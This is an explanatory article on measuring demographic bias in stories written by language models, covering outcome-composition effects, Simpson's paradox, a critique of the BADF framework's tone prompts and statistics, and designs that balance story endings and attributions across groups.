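The direct effect can be defined in more than one way. Pearl's "controlled" direct effect holds the mediator, here the ending, at one value for every story. In the combined example, where 90% of A's stories and 60% of B's end happily, changing the cue from A to B would not change the rate of "anxious" if every story ended happily, but would raise it by 30 points if every story ended badly. His "natural" direct effect keeps the mix of endings that one group would have had. With A's endings, the same change would raise the rate by 3 points, because a tenth of A's stories end badly.

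All of these figures are correct, but "the difference after controlling for outcome" could refer to any of them. If A's stories never ended badly, the natural direct effect of changing A to B would be zero, however harshly the model described B's failures. A researcher therefore needs to say which outcome or mix of outcomes the figure refers to.

The natural direct and indirect effects use the same arithmetic as the three-part version of Kitagawa's method. Keeping A's descriptions and switching to B's endings gives an indirect effect of 6 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 9 of the 18 total points, and the interaction accounts for the other 9. Pearl shows that in a purely linear system, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

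Treating these numbers as causal effects also requires assuming that nothing else in the story influences both the outcome and the description. Stories can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a model writes stories in which young characters fail only after something serious, such as an illness, while old characters fail for no particular reason. Unhappy stories about young characters would then contain more illness and, as a result, more anxiety. Old characters would seem calmer than young characters with the same outcome, even if age had no direct effect on how the model described anyone's feelings.

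*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a simpler example of the same effect. Two coin tosses are independent, but once you know that at least one coin came up tails, learning that the first is heads tells you that the second is tails. Selecting cases by a result makes the causes of that result correlated, and selecting stories by their endings can make a character's age correlated with the events of the plot.

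The causal order within the model is also uncertain. Calling the outcome a mediator assumes that it shapes the description, as when a model makes a character nervous from the start because the story is heading for failure. A model could also write "anxious" in the first paragraph because of the identity cue and then base the plot on the character's anxiety. In that case, the description causes the outcome, and holding the outcome fixed could remove or distort part of the association the researcher wants to measure.

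These problems don't affect the arithmetic of the decomposition, which makes no assumption about what causes what. *Decomposing mental health inequities* contrasts it with mediation analysis on this point. The decomposition still measures how much of the gap is associated with the mix of endings, but a researcher needs a better design to show that the endings caused that part of the gap. One option is to specify the outcome in the prompt and assign it at random, so that the researcher sets both the demographic cue and the ending. The researcher can then estimate Pearl's controlled direct effect, provided that the model follows the instruction.

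### When the pooled gap points the wrong way

Unequal endings can do more than exaggerate a gap. In this last invented example, the model uses "anxious" for A's characters more often than for B's in both kinds of story.

| Group | Stories that end happily | "Anxious" in happy stories | "Anxious" in unhappy stories | "Anxious" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15% | 55% | 19% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 50% | 26% |

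A's rate is 5 points higher than B's in both the happy and the unhappy stories, yet B's overall rate is 7 points higher. The difference in their mix of happy and unhappy stories raises B's rate by 12 points relative to A's, and A's higher rate within each outcome offsets 5 of those points.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of known patients died in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China in every age group. This happened because a larger share of Italy's patients were old, and old patients were much more likely to die.

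A reversal is impossible if both groups have the same share of each outcome, because the overall gap is then an average of the gaps within the outcomes, with the same weights for both groups. Pearl proves a causal version of this rule, which holds only if the action under study does not change the sizes of the subgroups. An identity cue can change how many stories end badly, so a reversal remains possible in a story test unless the researcher balances the outcomes.

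When a reversal occurs, the pooled and separate figures are both accurate. Readers would meet more anxious characters from group B than from group A, even though the model would be more likely to describe a character from group A as anxious when the endings are alike. Because the outcome is a mediator, the pooled figure gives the correct total difference. If the outcome were a confounder, as gender is in the drug example, the separate figures would be the ones to trust.

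Full reversals are probably uncommon. In simulations cited by the encyclopedia, their probability was at most about 3% in randomly generated tables, though data from stories isn't random. It is probably more common for a pooled figure to hide an opposite change in some of the data, and equal shares don't prevent that.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found such a case when they trained three small models to avoid gender bias and then tested them on all nine categories of BBQ. The pooled scores improved for most categories. But on questions whose text didn't give enough information to answer them, all three models did significantly worse on physical appearance. Half of the questions in each BBQ category are ambiguous in this way, both before and after training, so a change in the mix can't explain the difference. Gains on the clear questions offset losses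 on the ambiguous ones in the pooled scores.

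## Prompts that ask for mixed or negative experiences

The simplest way to get more unhappy stories is to use a sentiment-constrained prompt, which asks the model for a certain emotional range, such as mixed or negative experiences, without stating how the story should end. Pan and colleagues used such prompts in the Bias Association Discovery Framework (BADF), a larger procedure that looks for any description a model gives to one group more than to others, without starting from a list of stereotypes. Their counts for women and men rose with these prompts. The effect was large for gender and small for race and religion, and the reasons for it are less clear than the totals suggest.

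### The three prompts

The base prompt asks for a story of at most ten sentences about two characters in a real-world situation at a given place. The 87 places fall into ten categories, such as healthcare, which includes a hospital and a pharmacy, and law and policy, which includes a courthouse and a prison. The two characters always come from different groups, such as a man and a woman or a Christian and a Muslim.

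In the gender prompts, a first name is the only identity cue. There are five pairs of names and 20 stories per pair at each place, making 8,700 stories. The race and religion prompts add a label, as in "Lamar, black race" or "Lily, a Buddhist". Each of these two categories has four groups, which form six pairs. Each pair of groups has two sets of names, with ten stories per set at each place, making 10,440 stories per category. Only two names represent each racial or religious group. Both Asian characters, Zhang and Yue, have Chinese names, so a result for "Asian" may not hold for characters with Indian names such as Priya.

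The base stories can be quite gentle. In one sample, Emily nervously clutches her textbook on the last day of exams while John chats by the lockers. They discover a shared interest in writing, and the story ends with John smiling hopefully.

The other two prompts add instructions to this request. The Balanced-Valence prompt asks for both positive and negative experiences. It tells the model to let events develop naturally, without forcing a happy ending or avoiding conflict, and to include any setbacks that arise as well as moments of real happiness or support. The Negative prompt is nearly identical, but it asks only for negative experiences and leaves out the mention of happiness and support.

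Pan and colleagues describe the Negative prompt as discouraging positive resolutions, but its wording is weaker. It tells the model not to force a happy ending, which still allows one, and it asks for setbacks only "if they arise". A story would comply if Emily panicked before the exam and then passed it. The prompt also doesn't specify which of the two characters should have the bad experience.

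### From stories to associations

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads each story and lists the defining features of each character. It then checks the list against the story, removes anything unsupported and splits compound phrases, so a character who chats casually and seems laid-back is listed as "conversational" and "laid-back". A separate program merges phrases with similar meanings. Qwen's instructions exclude abstract outcomes and the character's growth, so the lists mostly don't record how the stories turn out.

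Pan and colleagues checked 50 stories by hand. About 93% of the extracted concepts were correct, and the extraction found nearly 99% of the concepts it should have. A few entries in the results still look like mistakes. One of the top associations for Buddhist characters is "collaborates with a Buddhist", although no story pairs two Buddhists. Qwen probably attributed the other character's feature to the Buddhist.

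BADF then counts the concepts separately in each category of places and gives every concept a distinctiveness score for every group:

S(Y, A) = [n(Y, A) − the smallest n(Y, B) among the other groups B] / N(A)

Here n(Y, A) is the number of group A's characters whose lists contain concept Y, and N(A) is the total number of group A's characters in that category of places. BADF sets negative scores to zero. A chi-squared test then checks whether the concept's frequency differs among the groups by more than chance would explain. BADF keeps the concept for group A if the score is above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

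Finally, Qwen removes concepts that could never apply to anyone outside the group, such as "female" for women. The filter is deliberately narrow and keeps "meditates" on the list for Buddhists, since anyone can meditate.

With two groups, the score is the gap between them. With four, it compares each group with whichever of the others has the lowest count, which can be misleading. In this invented example, four groups have 300 characters each.

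| Group | Characters called "frustrated" | Share | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 13.3% | 6.7 points |
| B | 39 | 13.0% | 6.3 points |
| C | 38 | 12.7% | 6.0 points |
| D | 20 | 6.7% | 0 |

The chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so BADF records an association with frustration for each of A, B and C. But those three groups hardly differ from one another. The main difference is that the model describes D's characters as frustrated less often.

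The same thing happens in the published results. Under the Negative prompt, "feels frustrated" in the workplace, frustration in sports settings and anxiety in technology settings are each among the ten highest-scoring associations for Asian, Black and white characters. Three groups can all score above zero only if the fourth has the lowest count, so these nine entries reflect only three findings, which are that the model used each of these descriptions least often for Middle Eastern characters.

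Totals for gender also can't be compared with totals for race or religion, because a concept that passes the test in one category of places adds one association to the gender total but can add three to the race or religion total.

### How the counts changed with the prompt

Pan and colleagues compared the three prompts on one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

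| Group | Base | Balanced-Valence | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 277 | 423 | 524 |
| Men | 167 | 251 | 329 |
| **Gender, total** | **444** | **674** | **853** |
| Asian | 684 | 651 | 674 |
| Black | 590 | 591 | 632 |
| Middle Eastern | 655 | 634 | 643 |
| White | 630 | 701 | 690 |
| **Race, total** | **2,559** | **2,577** | **2,639** |
| Buddhist | 755 | 702 | 735 |
| Christian | 722 | 785 | 818 |
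| Jewish | 678 | 687 | 742 |
| Muslim | 832 | 856 | 856 |
| **Religion, total** | **2,987** | **3,030** | **3,151** |

The gender total is 92% higher under the Negative prompt than under the base prompt, the race total is 3% higher and the religion total is 5% higher. These totals fit Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the Negative prompt consistently produces the most associations, but the counts for some groups do not. The counts for Asian, Middle Eastern and Buddhist characters are highest under the base prompt, and the count for white characters is highest under the Balanced-Valence prompt. The published counts have no error margins, and a change of 10 or 20 in a count above 600 could easily be noise.

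The different cues may explain why only gender changed much. A first name gives the model little to write about, so differences between Emily and John may appear only when something goes wrong in the plot. A label such as "a Buddhist" supplies material for any story, happy or sad. Under the base prompt, the ten highest-scoring religious associations all link Buddhists with meditation, mindfulness or a search for peace, which can feature in a story where nothing goes wrong.

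### Other reasons for a higher count

BADF counts a concept separately in each category of places, so calling women anxious can add up to ten associations, and near-synonyms can add more. For example, the women's top ten under the base prompt includes both "experienced anxiety" and "nervous" in healthcare. Eight of the men's top ten are versions of being supportive, and one of those appears twice. A prompt that leads the model to use more words for the same feeling could therefore raise the count without adding a new kind of difference. For this reason, a rise from 444 to 853 does not mean that the model has twice as many stereotypes about gender.

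Most of the differences are also tiny. Across the three prompts, the average score for a group is between 0.18 and 0.48 percentage points. For women under the base prompt it is 0.45 points, or about four of the 870 characters in an average category of places. BADF has no minimum size for a difference, whereas Le Jeune and colleagues use a lift threshold.

The averages are too small for the printed formula. A gap between women and men needs at least four characters to reach significance, and no category of places has more than 1,200 characters of either gender. Every significant score should therefore be at least 0.33 points, but the reported average for men under the Negative prompt is 0.32. Pan and colleagues may have divided by something larger than the number of characters, such as the number of extracted concepts.

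The statistical test is also lenient. A concept that appears only three times, always for the same one of four racial groups, passes the chi-squared test with a p-value of about 0.03. That test is an approximation that works poorly with such small counts. An exact calculation gives about 0.06, so the concept should fail. Le Jeune and colleagues chose Fisher's exact test because the chi-squared approximation was often unsuitable for their sample sizes.

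Neither the main paper nor its appendix mentions a correction for multiple testing. Testing 10,000 concepts with no real difference at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 500 false positives, and testing 15,000 would produce about 750. If unhappy stories contain a wider emotional vocabulary, BADF tests more concepts and therefore produces more false positives.

The reported p-values allow a rough check of whether chance explains the result. If no real differences existed, the p-values below 0.05 would be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.05 and average about 0.025. The reported averages range from 0.012 for Jewish characters to 0.018 for men, both under the base prompt. The lists therefore can't consist entirely of chance findings, but chance could account for up to half of the entries in some lists and up to 70% in others.

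For gender, false positives don't seem to explain the increase in associations. Women gained 247 associations between the base prompt and the Negative prompt. If all of those were due to chance, the average p-value for women would have risen from 0.013 to about 0.019, but it stayed at 0.013. For men, chance would have raised the average from 0.018 to more than 0.021, but it fell to 0.014. Most of the additional gender associations therefore probably reflect real differences between the female and male characters in these stories.

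This estimate depends on the individual p-values being roughly right. They may not be, because the chi-squared test treats every character as an independent observation, but each story contributes two characters who share a plot. The test will exaggerate the evidence for a difference if one character is nervous because the other is calm, and understate it if a gloomy plot makes both anxious.

Changes unrelated to tone also raised the counts. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, produced 866 gender associations with the base prompt, slightly more than Llama-3.2-3B produced with the Negative prompt. Pan and colleagues also tried what they call open-box generation, which copies Llama's internal representation of the two characters and the place into a generic request for a story. Without any instruction about tone, this produced 598 gender associations and 2,706 racial ones, compared with 2,639 racial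 associations for the Negative prompt. A higher count shows that the two sets of stories differ, but not that the base stories contained a hidden bias.

### Associations that persist under every prompt

The individual associations are more informative than the totals. Pan and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring associations for each group under each prompt. Women are associated with being anxious or nervous in all three lists for four kinds of place: law and policy, healthcare, education, and economics, which includes banks and investment firms. Men are associated with being supportive in all three lists for economics and for law and policy.

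These associations appear with or without a request for negative experiences, so the cheerful tone of the base stories can't be their only source. They may still come from unequal outcomes. Every gender story has one woman and one man, and the model may tend to give the woman the problem and have the man help her. In the base stories set in healthcare, women are associated with the feature "experienced anxiety" and men with "supports a friend", which would fit a plot where the woman is the patient and the man is visiting her.

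A prompt that constrains sentiment sets the mood of the whole story but not which character suffers. Even if every story were equally sad, women could get most of the bad outcomes, and part of the gap in anxiety between women and men would come from that difference in outcomes. To rule that out, a researcher would have to specify the same outcome for both characters.

Other associations reach the top ten only under the Negative prompt. Women are portrayed as frustrated in sports, art and leisure, and environmental settings. Men are portrayed as apologetic, preoccupied and easily distracted, and as "incarcerated" in law and policy settings. Each list shows only ten of hundreds of associations, so the same concepts may also appear lower in the rankings for the other prompts.

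"Incarcerated" describes what has happened to a character more than what he is like. One of the nine places in law and policy is a prison. A cheerful story set there can be about a visitor or a teacher, but an unhappy one is more likely to be about a prisoner, and the model evidently gives that role to men more often than to women. That is unsurprising, since most real prisoners are men, but it is a difference in outcomes and doesn't show whether the model would describe a female prisoner differently from a male one.

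### When a negative prompt changes the topic

For race, the Negative prompt changed what the stories were about as well as their tone. Under the base prompt, the leading associations for Asian characters include being brilliant with technology and working as a seasoned financial analyst. Under the Negative prompt, they include struggling to communicate and belonging to a marginalized immigrant group. Black characters in media settings address racial tensions under the base prompt but struggle with them under the Negative prompt, where they also experience racial scrutiny in art and leisure settings.

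The contrast is sharpest between white and Middle Eastern characters. Under the Negative prompt, the ten leading associations for white characters are all ordinary feelings of nervousness, anxiety, frustration or exasperation, while the ten for Middle Eastern characters all concern migration, language, cultural differences or prejudice. Examples include "limited English proficiency" in healthcare and "struggles with biases" in media.

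The Negative prompt doesn't mention immigration or racism, but it tells the model very little about the characters beyond a name, a label and a place. When the model has to invent a realistic problem for "Khalid, middle-east race" at a hospital, the label is the most obvious material. For "Jim, white race", the model seems to choose a more general problem. The prompt can therefore produce two unhappy stories about different problems, such as a white patient who is tired of waiting and a Middle Eastern patient who can't make the doctor understand him.

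Asking for negative stories can complicate the comparison it was supposed to improve if the model gives patients from different groups different problems. Any difference in the patients' traits could then come from their group, their problem or both. Labelling both stories "negative" doesn't separate these explanations, so a researcher would need to compare characters with the same kind of problem as well as the same kind of ending.

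The change of topic can be evidence of bias. Nothing in the prompt suggests that Khalid is a recent immigrant or speaks poor English, so a model that often assumes so is relying on a stereotype. The lists show which kinds of trouble the model gives mainly to which groups, but they don't show how often it makes such assumptions, because a concept can rank near the top with only a small lead over the least frequent group.

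Stories that leave out such hardship can also mislead. Liu and colleagues describe research on stories about noncitizens in which ChatGPT and Gemini defaulted to an upbeat hero's journey towards economic assimilation. The stories gave little attention to trauma, irregular migration status and the experiences of non-white immigrants. By that standard, a prompt that brings discrimination into the story corrects an omission. Whether the result is a stereotype depends on how often the model writes about such hardship and for which characters. An occasional language barrier is realistic, but a model reduces Middle Eastern characters to their background if it rarely gives them any other kind of problem.

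Some of this pattern probably comes from the explicit labels. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a study of prompts that ask a model to adopt the persona of someone from a given group, found that models often portrayed people who weren't white mainly through their identity. They also gave Black personas a story of resilience. The portrayals changed considerably depending on how the prompt indicated the group, and using last names showed promise for reducing bias. Repeating the BADF experiment with surnames instead of phrases such as "middle-east race" would help show how much of the shift comes from the negative tone and how much from the label.

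Another approach is to specify the problem in the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues used fixed scenarios such as chronic pain or a car accident, so the model can't make language problems the main event for one group and a slow queue the main event for another. It can still add a language barrier to a hospital visit, but the addition is easier to recognize as an association. Le Jeune and colleagues criticize BADF for its narrow scope (English only, three demographic categories and a few open models), but they did not adopt or test its tone prompts.

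### Whether the stories followed the instructions

A manipulation check tests whether the stories have the outcome or sentiment that the prompt asked for. Pan and colleagues report no such check in the paper or the appendix. Their manual checks cover the extraction, merging and filtering of concepts. The tone probably did change, since frustration is prominent in many of the word lists for the Negative prompt and rare in those for the base prompt. But the lists don't show how many stories ended badly, or whether the change was equally strong for every group.

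If the model followed the Negative prompt fully for Black characters but softened it for white ones, the prompt itself would create a difference in composition between the two groups' stories.

Small models may not follow such instructions reliably. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025), five models wrote 148,082 short children's stories, most of them from prompts that asked for certain personality traits or a certain kind of ending. Then 58 people and five language models rated how clearly the requested feature came through in samples of the stories, on a scale from 1 to 5 with 3 as neutral.

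The average rating was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 2.9 for the smallest model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model in the BADF comparison has fewer than half as many parameters. The figures don't predict how well Llama followed the Negative prompt, because the two models come from different families and the ratings combine traits with endings, but they make it risky to assume that Llama complied.

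Masoudian and colleagues also found that the tone of a prompt can affect which characters appear. Their prompts left gender open, and they measured the balance of male and female words in each story. In four of the five models, asking for positive traits shifted the balance towards female words compared with stories with no requested trait, even when the traits were ones psychologists class as stereotypically male. Negative stereotypically male traits shifted it towards male words. A negative prompt that leaves identity open could therefore change the mix of characters as well as their experiences. BADF avoids this problem by naming both characters in the prompt.

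Checking the tone need not take much work. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) demonstrates a method on long story prompts that tend to produce negative text. The method has a model write ten stories per prompt, averages their automatic sentiment scores, and looks for sentences in the prompt whose removal makes the negative tone disappear. It could show whether the model is responding to the Negative prompt's request for negative experiences or to its instruction not to force a happy ending.

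Sentiment scores would not show how the stories end, which requires a separate check. Pan and colleagues have released their stories, so other researchers could run both checks on them and compare the results group by group. Their conference poster lists further prompt settings as future work.

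## Matched prompts and balanced sets of outcomes

When a prompt asks for a sad story, as Pan and colleagues' prompts did, the model determines who suffers and how. Matched prompts, which are identical except for the identity cue, give the researcher more control. If the stories for two groups then differ by more than chance, the cue must be the reason. But the model may still produce different endings for different groups. To prevent that, the researcher can also state the ending in the prompt and give every group each ending equally often. The researcher can then compare women who fail with men who fail, and test whether the gap between groups is wider after failure than after success.

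### Changing one word in a bedtime story

*Once Upon a Bias* relies on matched prompts alone. In each prompt, a narrator asks for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words for a daughter or a son and mentions the family's country of origin. Muthukumarana and colleagues used 12 narrators, including a grandmother, an uncle and a family doctor, and 35 countries. They ran every combination of narrator, country and child's gender five times on each of 16 models, which would have produced 67,200 stories. After they removed refusals and failed outputs, 62,873 remained.

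They then counted words from published word lists and compared the rates with a log-rate ratio:

G = log(rate in stories for sons / rate in stories for daughters)

G is zero if the rates are equal and positive if the words are more common in stories for sons. Because of the logarithm, doubling and halving count as changes of the same size. The percentages below come from a version of G that compares daughters and sons within the same model, narrator and country.

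| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

Stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words with every narrator and every country, although the agency difference ranged from almost nothing for the Philippines to about 16% for Iran. The balance shifted towards agency for sons in all 15 models with enough data, and the shift was statistically significant in 14. It came mainly from fewer communion words in GPT-4.1 and mainly from more agency words in Gemma 3 12B.

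The differences are also small. An extra 2.7 agency words per 1,000 is less than half a word in a 150-word story, which a parent would hardly notice. Small differences also make it important to repeat the runs. GPT-4.1's agency difference changed sign across the five runs, ranging from about −2% to +3%, while its communion difference was negative every time.

Three people also compared 50 matched pairs of stories. They agreed well with one another, but their judgements correlated much more strongly with the word counts for communion (0.67) than for agency (0.25) or ability (0.04). The counts are therefore good evidence about vocabulary but weaker evidence about how capable the characters seem. The counts also cover every character in a story, and the hero of a story for a son may be a girl, so the study shows what models write for boys and girls, which may differ from how models portray them.

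Muthukumarana and colleagues did not record how the stories ended. Words for bad moral character were 19% more common in stories for sons, which suggests that the plots may differ. Those stories may contain more thieves and liars, and a hero who has to catch a thief will probably be described with more agency words than one who makes a friend. This could explain part of the agency gap, and matching can't rule it out.

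### Migrant women and men in the same situations

A prompt can fix more of the plot by describing an event. *Who is feared and who is protected?* (Dolunay and Arpalıklı, 2026) used 18 situations involving an "adult woman migrant" or an "adult man migrant", such as finishing a language course, facing discrimination from a landlord or arguing over a ticket. Each prompt asked OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra for six sentences about the person's likely emotions, other people's reactions and how the person comes across. Running each prompt five times in each of five languages produced 900 texts. Women and men appear equally often in each situation, so a different mix of situations can't explain differences in how the model portrays them.

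The main analysis made seven comparisons between genders, each within the relevant situations. For example, one compared how often texts about achievement mention competence or initiative. None showed a significant difference, and the largest gap was 5.3 percentage points. But each comparison had only 75 texts per gender, and some confidence intervals included differences of around 20 points, so the results are compatible with both equal treatment and a fairly large bias.

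A broader, exploratory search found words for threat or suspicion in 36.0% of the texts about men and 26.9% of those about women. The difference remained statistically significant after a correction for testing ten word categories, and the rate was higher for men in 13 of the 18 situations. This difference doesn't show that the model portrayed men as more dangerous, because a text can mention a threat in order to deny it. In the ticket dispute, 29 of 50 texts explicitly denied that the person was threatening. Similarly, some Chinese texts used the word for "helpless" to say that a woman was not seen as helpless.

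Dolunay and Arpalıklı publish the counts for each situation, which can be grouped by what happens to the person. The table shows how many texts in three of the six groups contain a threat word.

| Type of situation | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 15 of 75 (20%) | 12 of 75 (16%) | 4 points |
| Belonging | 9 of 75 (12%) | 3 of 75 (4%) | 8 points |
| Rejection and injustice | 50 of 75 (67%) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 27 points |

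The gap is about 23 points wider after rejection than after achievement, a difference the overall gap of 9 points does not show. But the margin of error on that difference is roughly 20 points, and rejection was singled out only after all the counts were known, so a larger study is needed to test whether the difference is real.

### Crossing identity with outcome

A balanced outcome set gives each group the same endings equally often, so that the groups can be compared within each ending. For example, the researcher might ask for a story about a woman who enrols in a language course and either passes the final exam, passes the written part but not the spoken part, or fails both. She is 70 in half of the prompts and 25 in the other half. Nine more settings, such as a driving test and a job application, each have three endings of their own. Repeating each prompt 20 times gives 2 groups × 3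 endings × 10 settings × 20 repeats = 1,200 stories.

Each group then has 200 stories with each ending. In this invented example, the researcher counts the stories that call the main character anxious.

| Ending | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 of 200 (10%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 2 points |
| Mixed | 40 of 200 (20%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 8 points |
| Failure | 60 of 200 (30%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 15 points |

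The average gap is 8.3 points, and none of it is a composition difference, because both groups have the same mix of endings. The average still hides how strongly the gap depends on the ending. The interaction measures that:

Interaction = (B's rate − A's rate after failure) − (B's rate − A's rate after success)

Here the interaction is 15 − 2 = 13 points. A positive interaction means that the gap between the groups is wider when characters fail than when they succeed. An interaction of zero means only that the gap is the same after success and failure, so a model that called B's characters anxious 15 points more often after both would score zero. Studies should therefore always report the gaps alongside the interaction. The mixed ending shows whether the gap widens gradually or only when the character fails completely.

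The result can also depend on whether the researcher subtracts the rates or divides them. In the migrant texts, the gap in points is largest for rejection, but the ratio is largest for belonging, where men's texts contain threat words three times as often as women's. That ratio is based on only 12 texts. With a rare word, the gap in points can be larger in failure texts than in success texts while the ratio is smaller. The safest approach is to choose the scale before seeing the results or to report both.

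Muthukumarana and colleagues calculated an interaction on the ratio scale, using the narrator's gender instead of the story's ending. When a woman told the story, the rate of high-sociability words for sons was 0.886 times the rate for daughters. When a man told it, the ratio was 0.819. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.924, so the gap between sons and daughters was wider with male narrators. For agency words, the interaction was too small to distinguish from zero. The same calculation would work with happy and unhappy endings.

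### How many stories an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to measure than an average gap because it combines four rates, each with its own random error. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives its variance as the sum of four terms:

Variance of the interaction = s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + s₃²/n₃ + s₄²/n₄

Each term is the variance within one combination of group and ending, divided by the number of stories with that combination. The combinations with the fewest stories tend to contribute the most to the sum, which is the statistical reason for balancing the endings. In the example, the interaction has a standard error of 5.7 points with 200 successes and 200 failures per group. With 380 successes and 20 failures per group, the standard error would be 15.3 points for the same total number of stories.

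Even in the balanced design, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point interaction runs from about 2 to 24 points. The average gap across all three endings has a margin of error of less than 5 points. A study can therefore be large enough to show that the groups differ but too small to show whether the difference depends on the ending.

*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an interaction half the size of the main effect, with twice the standard error, takes 16 times the sample to detect with the same reliability. This is because the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large, and that ratio grows with the square root of the sample size. With rates like those in the example, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction would require about 2,000 stories for each combination of group and ending, or 12,000 in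 total.

More repeats of one setting, such as a language course, give a more precise estimate of how the model writes about that setting, but they don't show whether the result applies to others. If the gap between groups varies a lot between settings, 20 settings with 10 repeats each will be more informative than 10 settings with 20 repeats each, for the same total number of stories.

The difference between the highest and lowest of six groups shouldn't be compared with the difference between two repeated runs, because six random numbers spread out more than two. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the first difference will be about 2.25 times the second on average, even if the model treats all six groups identically. An earlier draft of the paper made this mistake and took a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias. A fair comparison would use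 the spread of six repeated runs for the same group.

### Explaining the same success or failure

When the prompt fixes the ending, the model can still give different reasons for it. Margaret might fail her exam because she didn't study, because she has no talent for languages, because the exam was unusually hard or because she was unlucky. Psychologists who study attribution, the way people explain events, call effort and ability internal causes, and difficulty and luck external ones. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models attribute outcomes to different causes depending on the group.

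The researchers had GPT-4o write 400 templates, with 20 about success and 20 about failure for each of ten areas of life. In one, a person wins a national maths competition, and in another, a person fails a final maths exam. The researchers filled in the templates with women's and men's names from six racial groups, six religions and 15 nationalities, which produced about 140,000 prompts. Each prompt offers four explanations for the outcome. The competition winner, for example, practised for months, had a natural gift, got easy questions or had recently studied the right topics by luck.

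The score is the difference between the model's probabilities for internal and external explanations:

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

If a model gives effort 50%, ability 20%, difficulty 20% and luck 10%, then d = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A high score means the person gets the credit for a success or the blame for a failure, so averaging the two outcomes would mix credit with blame. According to the appendix, the researchers calculated d from log-probabilities. That would put it on a different scale from the printed formula, so its size is hard to interpret.

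#### One person at a time

Raj and colleagues summarise their single-character results as showing that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but the detailed results are more mixed. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while white and Black men both received mostly external ones. The models often blamed failure on internal causes when the character was Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean, a list that doesn't fit the usual idea of marginalised groups.

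The three models also differed. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, tended to attribute both success and failure to difficulty and luck. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort. In a comparison of three Llama models, the smallest gave more external explanations for failure than for success, while the largest did the opposite. These differences make it premature to generalize about how language models explain success.

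The significance tests in this part of the study check whether each group's d differs from zero, which represents an even split between internal and external explanations. They don't test whether groups differ from each other. Between 78% and 89% of the results remained significant after the main correction for multiple testing, but if a model gave every group a d of 0.4, all the tests could be significant without any bias. A test for bias would have to compare the groups' scores after the same outcome. The researcher could then subtract the gap after success from the gap after failure, as in the 1,200-story design, but the paper does not report that interaction.

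#### Two people with the same outcome

In a second experiment, two people both succeed or both fail, and the model explains each result separately. Raj and colleagues compare a person's d in the pair with the same person's d when they appear alone.

| Model | Effect of pairing after success | Effect of pairing after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | More internal (more credit) | More internal (more blame) |
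| Qwen-32B | More external (less credit) | More internal (more blame) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | More internal (more credit) | More internal (more blame) |

The paper concludes that pairing reduces credit for success and increases blame for failure. Blame for failure increased in all three models, but only Qwen gave less credit for success, and the reduction was largest for East Asian characters. After failure, Qwen blamed East Asian characters less than others and white characters more, which Raj and colleagues note runs counter to real-world power relations.

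Aya and Llama gave Black, white and Hispanic characters more internal explanations when they were paired with a companion, whatever the companion's identity, so some of the shift seems to come from the mere presence of a second person. Comparing a study of single characters with a study of pairs is therefore risky.

The companion's identity can have a large effect in other tasks. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and changed the gender of each side. Changing the poster to a woman reduced the odds that a model blamed her by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Changing the other person to a woman made the odds of blaming the poster 2.7 to 9.2 times as high. Researchers who use stories with two characters should therefore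 balance the identities of both, even if they are interested in only one.

#### Limits of the templates and the format

The success and failure templates don't always match. Some failure sentences already give a reason, such as research that someone failed to present "due to technical issues" or a client lost because of poor coordination, while the matching success sentences don't. A stated reason leaves less room for the character's identity to affect the explanation, which could make the gap between groups look smaller after failure. Groups can still be compared within a template because they all get the same sentence, but these differences would distort a comparison of the gaps after success and failure.

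Raj and colleagues also tested whether Llama's answers changed when they introduced the group label with "X, who is" instead of "X, a". Depending on the area of life, the model picked the same explanation in 91% to 98% of cases for American characters, but in only 80% to 93% for African characters. Since this small rewording changed up to a fifth of the answers for one group, a gap of a few points between groups may not mean much.

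The main limitation is that the models chose from a list instead of writing stories. In a free story, a model may never explain the failure, or it may give a reason that isn't on the list, such as discrimination or a sick child. The experiment still shows that models can give two characters with the same stated outcome different amounts of credit or blame, which a researcher who recorded only the ending would miss. Another study would need to test whether models assign credit and blame in the same way when they write fiction.

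### Earlier research on how people explain success

*He's skilled, she's lucky* (Swim and Sanna, 1996) combined the results of earlier psychology experiments in which observers explained the successes and failures of women and men. The title describes the stereotype that many people expected such experiments to confirm.

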